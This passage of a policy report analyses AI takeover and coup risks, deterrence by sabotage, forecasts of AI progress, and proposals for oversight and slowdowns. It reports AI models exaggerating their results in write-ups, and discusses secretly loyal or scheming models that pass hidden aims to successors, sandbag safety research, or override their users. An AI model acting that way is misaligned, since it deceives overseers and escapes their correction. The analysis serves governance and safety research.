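Researchers could track this danger by recording when any model first passes a test of some dangerous ability and when a downloadable model first does. If the gap between those dates became shorter than the time hospitals and power companies need to install new defences, attackers would get each new ability before the defenders were ready.

### Power without helpers

Keeping the strongest systems in a few hands would slow their spread, but it creates the danger that Barak calls "overly obedient AI". He is optimistic that developers can make AI both superhuman and obedient. If they succeed, a government can have an endless supply of brilliant staff who never refuse an order. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* describes disobedient employees such as Petrov as essential to protecting humanity.

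Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Obedient machines would have stormed the Russian parliament during the attempted coup of August 1991, but Soviet special forces declined to, and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. They describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to the leader personally.
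- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains its models to serve that person covertly. The models help to build later ones and pass the loyalty on, until some of them work in the armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anything their opponents have.

The second route would be especially hard to notice because the systems would seem to obey their official users until the day of the coup.

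Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. The danger is also less pressing while armies still depend on people to drive vehicles and guard buildings. But plotters could succeed without replacing a whole army if they had enough force to take the capital and a way to keep everyone else from intervening.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a plotter would have to trust the AI completely, since few people would be available to check it. A system with hidden aims could then keep the power for itself, so an attempt at human tyranny would also increase the risk from rogue AI.

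Barak proposes keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and making sure they don't become rubber stamps. That is difficult, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. He also wants the public to be able to request the instructions and messages of government AI under freedom-of-information law. In this respect, obedient AI could improve on human officials, who sometimes conduct sensitive business by private phone. But a government could still classify the records. More broadly, he advises letting AI develop in the commercial sector first, so that society understands it better before governments rely on it for control.

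### Who can give an order and who can stop one

Spreading control of AI systems among many people risks misuse, while concentrating it risks tyranny. But the number of people in control matters less than how many of them must agree to an order. Suppose each of nine leaders has an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to give a disastrous order, and a 5 per cent chance of opposing a defence that everyone needs.

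| Who has to agree before the AI acts | Chance that the disastrous order goes through | Chance that the necessary defence fails to start |
|---|---|---|
| A single leader | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Any one of the nine | 37 per cent | Almost zero |
| All nine | Almost zero | 37 per cent |
| At least five of the nine | 0.003 per cent | 0.003 per cent |

A majority vote does well on both counts, which is one reason to put the most powerful systems under several independent institutions. The real benefit would be smaller than in the table, because leaders who belong to the same party or fear the same person don't decide independently. A vote also takes time, which could matter in a fast attack.

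The larger difficulty is that voting works only for a system the leaders share. Any leader who also has a private copy can act alone. The arrangement therefore needs a way to find and stop private projects, and Nielsen warns that people who monitor others gain power over them. He would like technology to limit that power, so that nobody has to trust the monitors. For example, encryption can let a company screen orders for dangerous DNA without reading the harmless ones. He finds such ideas promising but says a full solution is beyond current understanding.

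Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest several more immediate steps. AI companies could share their strongest systems with several outside parties and have auditors look for secret loyalties. Governments could buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect all of that work. It would be a bad sign if one office could change the instructions of a country's military AI without anyone else's approval.

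### Putting the law above the user

Barak's proposal that AI systems rank the constitution and other laws above anyone's orders would block the most obvious kind of coup. If a general told these systems to surround parliament, they would refuse, and investigators would later find a truthful record of the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI companies and governments to adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups.

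However, a law-abiding system would not do everything that disobedient people have done. No law required Petrov to distrust his computer, so a system that followed the procedures would have reported an attack. In Snowden's case, a secret court had approved the collection of Americans' phone records, and it was 2015 before an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A law-abiding system would probably have kept collecting the records until then.

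Rulers can also change the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent, and a system required to obey the law might well have enforced the decrees that followed. A ruler who cannot change the law could lie to the system, for instance by saying that the people inside parliament are armed terrorists. And anyone who can retrain the system can remove the requirement to obey the law.

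Ranking the law first is still worth doing, because it forces a plotter to take extra steps that other people may notice. An outside body could test how well this ranking works by giving government systems unlawful orders in exercises, some of them with a false but plausible justification. The testers should count the refusals and check whether the systems recorded the orders accurately.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how hard it is to agree on who sets the limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

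The government's refusal supports Barak's prediction that governments won't willingly deploy AI that refuses orders. But letting the supplier set the limits is also dangerous, because a company that can secretly alter an army's AI could plant the loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Limits that a legislature sets and courts can enforce are better than a company's terms of service or a minister's promise. Even then, as with the phone records, a system that must obey the law may have to act before judges have decided what the law requires.

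Some people would prefer AI with a conscience. In the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one reader proposed systems that usually do what their users want but override them to prevent a catastrophe. Another replied that if most people didn't believe in the danger, they would be furious with an AI that sabotaged projects against their will, and might go to war with it. A system that could override its users might have done what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false and didn't report it as an attack. But it would no longer be obedient, and people would have to trust its judgement about when to ignore them.

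### States that threaten to sabotage each other

A country's laws do little to restrain its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments could restrain each other through sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival trying to gain sole control of superhuman AI would disable the project before it succeeded. Because each government expects this, it has less reason to start such a project.

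The sabotage would start mild and escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Large data centres are good targets because they are expensive and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the rival before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible.

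Obedience would not remove a rival state's motive for sabotage, and might strengthen it. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superhuman AI peacefully. The more reliably the AI followed American orders, the more Russia would have to fear from them.

The main criticism is that governments may be unable to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold makes this case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and not show up in satellite images. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its US counterparts. Progress could also come too fast for spies to report, or take place across many laboratories at once. The spying itself could cause a crisis,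 because a government that steals secrets to monitor a rival can also use them to catch up.

A government could face a rival it cannot resist if it misses a real bid for dominance, or start a war if it mistakes a harmless project for one. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a real bid. Intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Even with agencies this accurate, about 73 per cent of alarms would be false, because real bids are so rare.

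Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superhuman AI and would exist without MAIM. In their view, frightened governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, mild first steps and inspections. They propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the main trigger and expect it to take months or years to produce superhuman AI, leaving time to respond. If it took days or weeks, as one critic suggests, a government might have to strike on its first suspicion.

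Researchers at RAND raised a different objection, that the threat might not deter anyone, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, and so may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project down, because protecting it from sabotage is expensive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

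Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that some rules for sabotage are better than none. They also present MAIM as a way to gain some years until governments can verify each other's promises, not as a permanent peace. It fits the world Herd thought people might survive for a while, where a few governments control the strongest systems. It offers no protection against a small group with a downloaded model, because such a group has no large data centre to threaten.

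Obedient AI could help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, but it would make MAIM more dangerous if they also let it launch sabotage. An officer can hesitate when an alarm seems doubtful, as Petrov did, but a system ordered to strike at a certain threshold would do so despite the doubt. Governments could run exercises to find out how much they depend on that hesitation, with analysts and AI systems judging a mixture of dangerous and harmless projects from incomplete evidence. If the AI systems ordered attacks on many projects that the analysts had correctly left alone, it would be reckless to give them the authority to act.

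## Estimating how long the window for control lasts and what it allows

Testing a new model, repairing a country's software and negotiating a treaty all take time. Barak expects obedient AI to dominate for years or decades, which would give people many chances to find and correct faults. They would have far fewer if superhuman AI arrived eight months after human-level AI.

The window for control is the period in which people, helped by obedient AI, can still prevent or stop a rogue superhuman AI. It differs from the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. The window can open before AI reaches human level, as soon as AI can do useful safety work. It can also close before AI is superhuman in every field, for example if a system that is still poor at law and management becomes good enough at biology to defeat people through that alone. Good defences might keep it open for a while after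 superhuman AI exists. Most forecasts are about how fast AI will progress around human level, so they are more direct evidence about the interval than about the window.

### What sets the length of the interval

The main reason to expect a short interval is that AI can do AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so this loop could speed up or slow down.

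Researchers describe the balance with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, its effort grows in step with its efficiency, and nothing else slows progress. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and shows the total time for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

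| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | About 8 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | About 2 years |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | About 13 months |

Small differences in *r* therefore matter a lot, and nobody knows *r* precisely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that, once AI had automated AI research, better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

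The table leaves out computing power. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, therefore separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon has to wait for chips. Better taste lets it learn more with the same chips. If a company can run 100 large experiments a month and learns something from five of them, a system that chooses twice as well gets ten useful results. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

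Uneven progress makes it hard to say when the interval begins. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, points out that an AI learning to run a café by trial and error, the way AI has learned to code, would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. By the time AI masters the last skills of this kind, it may be far beyond people at everything else. The interval would then be very short under the strict definition of human-level AI, which requires AI to be able to do nearly all cognitive work, even if progress had been slow. Estimating when AI will gain particular abilities, such as hacking, biology and AI research, is more useful for planning defences than waiting for a single human-level date.

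### What the models forecast

In 2023, Davidson built a model in which AI improves with "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold.

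Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Model uses different milestones. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research. The next milestone is AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is somewhat above this report's human level. The last is superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

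| Forecast | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI that could do all of them | 25 per cent chance of under 1 year, 50 per cent of under 3, 80 per cent of under 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | Superhuman AI | Probably under 1 year, unless people choose to go slower |
| AI Futures Model with Eli Lifland's settings, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superhuman AI | 26 per cent chance of under 1 year, 43 per cent of under 3 |
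| Lifland's own judgement, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superhuman AI | 30 per cent chance of under 1 year, 60 per cent of under 3 |

Only Davidson's second estimate covers this exact interval. Lifland, one of the model's creators, measures from automated coding, which may come well before human-level AI. That would make the interval he implies shorter than his figures. He adjusted his own forecast towards faster progress, partly because the model omits automated chip research and production.

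The group has revised its dates repeatedly. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because progress in programming had been faster than expected. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the dates only slightly.

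A larger change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. The new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI.

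If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, got the same figure and calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI will match the top experts before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The news also changed the mind of Christiano, who once wrote a well-known argument for a slow transition. He now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

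These forecasts deserve attention, but they are fragile. In August, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November, and they have not settled on what the model got wrong. Most of their methods put the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods rely on figures about one company. METR's public report omits the evidence for a key conclusion, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Most of the tests behind the combined score have clear goals and checkable results, the kind of task AI was already best at.

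### Evidence for a slower course

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment that tested the skill that matters most in these models. It asked AI to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

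The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most of the ideas human researchers try fail. One task is also a small sample. Still, results of 2 per cent and 15 per cent are far from what a system would need to make human researchers unnecessary.

METR's estimate and Epoch AI's result can both be right. An AI that instantly did about 40 per cent of the work of AI research would make research about 1.7 times as fast. It could do that by writing code and running routine experiments, without inventing anything. In practice it would probably have to do more than 40 per cent to reach that speed, because faster work doesn't make experiments run faster. But Amdahl's law limits this kind of speed-up. If people still have to do a quarter of the work, research can go at most four times as fast.

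Ord expects something like this. He imagines thousands of researchers and AI systems working together, with AI taking over the coding first and the choice of research questions much later, if at all. Progress might then level off as problems become harder, though he also considers an explosion credible. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from about three years to more than a century. He gave these views in July, before METR's study of Anthropic.

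He also doubts that a superhuman intellect would be ready for every job. It might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate who has never lived through a recession or a lawsuit, and gaining a senior manager's experience could take from six months to 20 years. This delay could keep the window for control open after the interval has ended. It offers less protection against hacking, which an AI can practise on thousands of copies of real software.

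Epoch AI could distinguish the two views by repeating its experiment whenever people discover an important new method, using models trained before the discovery. If the models' share of the human gain climbs from 15 per cent towards 100 within a year, the ceiling is disappearing. If the share stays low while models keep improving at coding, Ord's course becomes more likely. Companies could also publish how long each improvement in their models takes and how much computing power it used, which would help distinguish a steady twofold speed-up from one that keeps doubling every six months.

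### A six-month lead in a short or long interval

A short interval isn't worse in every way. Suppose that a responsible developer is six months ahead of a reckless rival, that both progress steadily along the same path, and that governments start installing defences when the leader reaches human-level AI.

| | One-year interval | Ten-year interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the interval that the lead covers | Half | One twentieth |
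| The rival's best system when the leader reaches superhuman AI | Halfway between human-level and superhuman | Almost superhuman |
| Defences that take two years to install | A year late | Ready, with eight years to spare |

In the short interval, the obedient side has much better AI than its rival but old defences. In the long one, its defences are good, but it has almost no advantage in ability, and many other developers have had time to catch up. A plan that relies on staying ahead therefore works best if progress is fast, while slow progress is better for a plan that relies on clean air, secure software and alert institutions. Anyone who counts on both advantages is probably assuming that progress will be both fast and slow.

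If the interval is short, governments can improve their position by starting sooner. Defences they begin installing 18 months before human-level AI would be ready halfway through a one-year interval. Because nobody knows how long the interval will be, defences that work in both the short and long cases are a better investment than plans that suit only one. Ord adds that a five-year project can be worthwhile even if AI might overtake it. The chance of being too late might reduce the project's expected value by 20 or even 50 per cent, but this matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

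The six-month lead may grow or shrink. If progress speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Theft would shrink the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model.

Obedient AI also takes longer than rogue AI to affect the world. Davidson expected aligned AI to take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent of economic tasks to over 95 per cent, because companies are cautious and regulators and workers resist. A rogue system would not wait for any of them. So even a five-year interval might end with excellent defensive AI that most hospitals and power companies had not yet adopted.

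### When the leader's own newest model is the threat

A lead over rivals gives no direct protection if the rogue system is the leader's own newest model. The rogue system is then the strongest AI in the world, and the obedient systems that have to stop it are older and weaker. Defenders need to watch the gap between the newest model and the best model they have good reason to trust.

If a company finishes a new model every three months but needs six months of testing and ordinary use before it can trust one, its trusted model is always two generations behind. At a normal pace of progress, that gap is manageable and similar to the one between the best models and their followers. If progress is ten times faster and testing still takes six months, the trusted model is the equivalent of five years out of date. Engels and colleagues found that overseers succeed less often as the system they watch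 gets further ahead of them. Faster progress would therefore make it much harder for the company to oversee its newest model with its trusted one, though it would help the company against a slower rival.

The newest model may also be helping to build its successor. Ord warns that a scheming model could pass on its aims, so one failure could spoil every later generation. A rival's rogue system couldn't do this unless it broke in.

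A lead can still help indirectly, because a company that is six months ahead has time to wait before putting a new model to work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer use a new version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after giving an auditor the version's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, since some faults appear only over long tasks or in large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one version to be used early, for instance to fight a harmful model that was already loose. That exception is sensible, but it would let people rely on a barely tested system when a mistake would do the most harm.

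In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed laws that would bar a company from using a much stronger model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

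Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so when training starts they have better methods than they would have had in November. A wait before every new model has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop each time.

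| Wait before a company uses each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (first two estimates cover 60–90 days) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two estimates are Lifland's medians. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sources used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that the waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

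The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day waits. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is no substitute for stopping. If six more generations of models are needed to reach the most dangerous stage, the waits add up to only 12 weeks. But even if they barely delay superhuman AI, testers who spend two weeks studying a model before it writes any of its successor's code could catch a fault that would otherwise spread. The testers' findings should show whether the waits are useful. If they never find a reason to hold a model back, either the models are sound or two weeks is too short to find their faults.

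### Obedient AI as a safety researcher

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people could use the window. More capable AI can help developers build still more capable AI, but it can also help people make AI safer. It could find better ways to align models, measure how dangerous they are, and make it easier to hold development back, for example by improving methods of checking compliance with an agreement. Carlsmith wants this safety work to keep pace with the growth in capabilities. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal but cannot yet overpower people who take reasonable precautions, and he wants developers to stay there for as long as they can.

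The range of capability in which AI can help solve alignment but people can still control it may be narrow or may not exist. An AI that understands alignment well enough to solve it might also understand how to defeat the people overseeing it. AI could become able to design stronger models before it can design good tests of them. A scheming system could do honest work on capabilities while secretly holding back on safety research.

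A more ordinary problem is that people may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models exaggerated what they had achieved, and the researchers could tell because they compared the claims with a measured result. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a claim like "the next model will stay honest when it is ten times as capable". So obedient AI can help soonest with the parts of safety research that people can check, such as finding flaws that testers have planted in a model or proving that a program is secure.

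How much AI needs to speed up safety research depends on how long the window lasts. Suppose that making superhuman AI safe would take ten years of research at the old pace. In a five-year window, AI has to make that research twice as fast. In a one-year window, it has to make it ten times as fast, while competition pushes companies to use the same AI systems for more profitable work. Companies could report how much of their AI computing power goes to safety research, and how much that research has sped up compared with capabilities research. A company whose models improve at twice the old rate while its safety research speeds up by a tenth is using up the window with little gain in safety research.

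Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before critical abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. Nobody has a good way to settle this, because it requires predicting how long an unsolved problem will take to solve. Overestimating the time needed would delay the benefits of AI by some years, but underestimating it may leave people no later chance to correct the mistake.

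### A verified slowdown

If the natural interval is too short, people could try to lengthen it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to do this, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* describes it as a proposal for an international deal, led by the United States and China, to delay superhuman AI until 2040. Under the plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. They would publish everything except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their safety work.

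AI progress and its benefits would continue under the plan. In the plan's scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work. People would still face the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they would have about a decade to respond to it.

A slowdown would move the world from the first column of the lead-and-interval table towards the second. Defences that take two years to build would be ready, and companies could test each model for longer. But leads would shrink, and more people would have access to powerful systems unless the agreement also limited access. The agreement depends most on verification, because a secret project that continued at full speed would soon be far ahead of the others.

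Ord believes that people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers without having to trust each other. Somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Similarly, two governments could destroy equal amounts of computing power while the other watched. This works for large stocks of chips that both sides know about, but it doesn't address smuggled chips or better algorithms that let a small hidden project do the work of a large one.

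He also thinks a moratorium could backfire. Chips could pile up while it lasted, and if it collapsed, many developers would start racing from just below the permitted limit. But a ban that lasted for years might come to seem normal and discourage investment in what it prohibits. He gives the example of human cloning, which scientists mostly avoid because they think it is wrong, even though there aren't inspectors in every laboratory.

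Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have already criticised the plan, rejecting its assumption that superhuman AI would be disastrous. But 1,386 employees of leading AI companies want to be able to slow down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools this would require. The signatories point out that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal. He would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as competition allowed. Both men fear losing to China, but Lifland thinks Chinese leaders might agree to stop, while Amodei doesn't base his plans on that.

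### Allowing tools and barring autonomous superhuman AI

Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark would have the law restrict AI by type of system instead of by date. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes banning AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. It would still allow narrow systems of any ability, passive systems that answer questions, and general AI up to human level. It would also allow larger systems built from components, provided that no component came close to general human-level AI and people could understand how the components worked together.

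Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting to build superhuman AI. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and AI tools could make them far more productive. He admits that some cures would come later, which would hurt people who need them now. But people could still build superhuman AI later, and they may not be able to undo it if they rush.

Aguirre wants a guarantee for any autonomy that remains, which he defines as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Tegmark makes the same demand in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), comparing AI with other dangerous products. Regulators accept a jet engine if its chance of failure is below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor if its chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001 per cent per year. He would treat AI with human-level abilities like a drug that has not yet passed its trials.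 Companies could earn a great deal from it once they had shown that people could control it, so they would have a reason to find out how.

Testing alone could never show that a reactor meets the standard, since 95 per cent confidence would take about three million years of operation without a failure. Engineers instead calculate a reactor's risk from how its parts fail, and nobody can yet do that for a large language model. Aguirre hopes that AI will make it possible to prove properties of much larger programs, such as that a person can always switch them off, but until then Tegmark's rule would in practice be a ban.

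The two proposals also treat a reliably obedient superhuman AI differently from how this report's terms would. Tegmark calls any AI that people can control a tool. If developers proved that a superhuman system always obeyed, he would let them use it, even if it ran a whole economy on its own. This proof requirement protects against disobedient AI, but doesn't by itself prevent a small group from ordering an obedient system to seize power. Aguirre's limits on autonomy and scale protect better against such a takeover.

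Enforcement would be difficult for both. A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, but better software makes it less effective. If software becomes twice as efficient every year, chips that were below the limit can do eight times as much three years later, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit. Engineers could still turn permitted models into agents, and a law removes the competitive pressure to do so only in countries that enforce it.

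Tegmark expects governments to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for aircraft and medicines, and then to press other countries to follow. He thinks that if either the United States or China finishes the AI race, both lose. One reader replied that refusing to race is not enough, because the countries have to reach an agreement, and climate and nuclear weapons treaties show how hard that is. Another thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is worse than living under a permanent dictatorship. A government that fears the dictatorship more will be tempted to keep racing even if it accepts most of Tegmark's argument.

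Aguirre thinks institutions could probably manage AI tools as long as the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing. AI models have since become much stronger, particularly at hacking, so even if nobody builds anything more autonomous, supporters of the proposal need to show that institutions can still manage current tools.

### Handing protection to AI with good values

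Finally, people could use the window to prepare for giving up control. They would build AI with good values of its own and let it protect them, even from their own bad orders. Herd hopes for this eventually, and it resembles the best of Alexander's scenarios. It is also one of the options Byrnes considered drastic, because the AI would no longer accept correction.

Such an AI could respond to an attack without waiting for approval, and no general or chief executive could turn it against the public. It would not depend on a coalition of governments holding together for centuries. But people would have to agree on whose values to give it, and get those values right before handing over control. Even a small mistake could be permanent, and a system with bad aims would have a strong incentive to pass any test meant to detect them.

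Obedient AI lets people postpone deciding whether to hand control to an autonomous AI, but waiting is also risky. Suppose that each year under obedient AI carries a 2 per cent risk of permanent disaster through misuse, theft or a hidden flaw, and that an autonomous AI given control now would have a 30 per cent chance of having bad values. If another year of research would cut that chance to 20 per cent, waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 70 per cent to 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78 per cent. Once a further year of research would improve the odds by only one percentage point, waiting is no longer worth the 2 per cent risk.

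Nobody knows these numbers, but they show what we need to find out. If research on values is advancing quickly and the obedient systems are stable, people should keep control and wait. If the research has stalled, they should reduce the yearly risk, for instance by slowing development or banning the most dangerous systems, rather than hand control to an AI they don't understand. A government under attack would find that hard to accept if a guardian system promised to end the attack. It should therefore decide in advance what evidence it would need before handing over control, and who else would have to agree.
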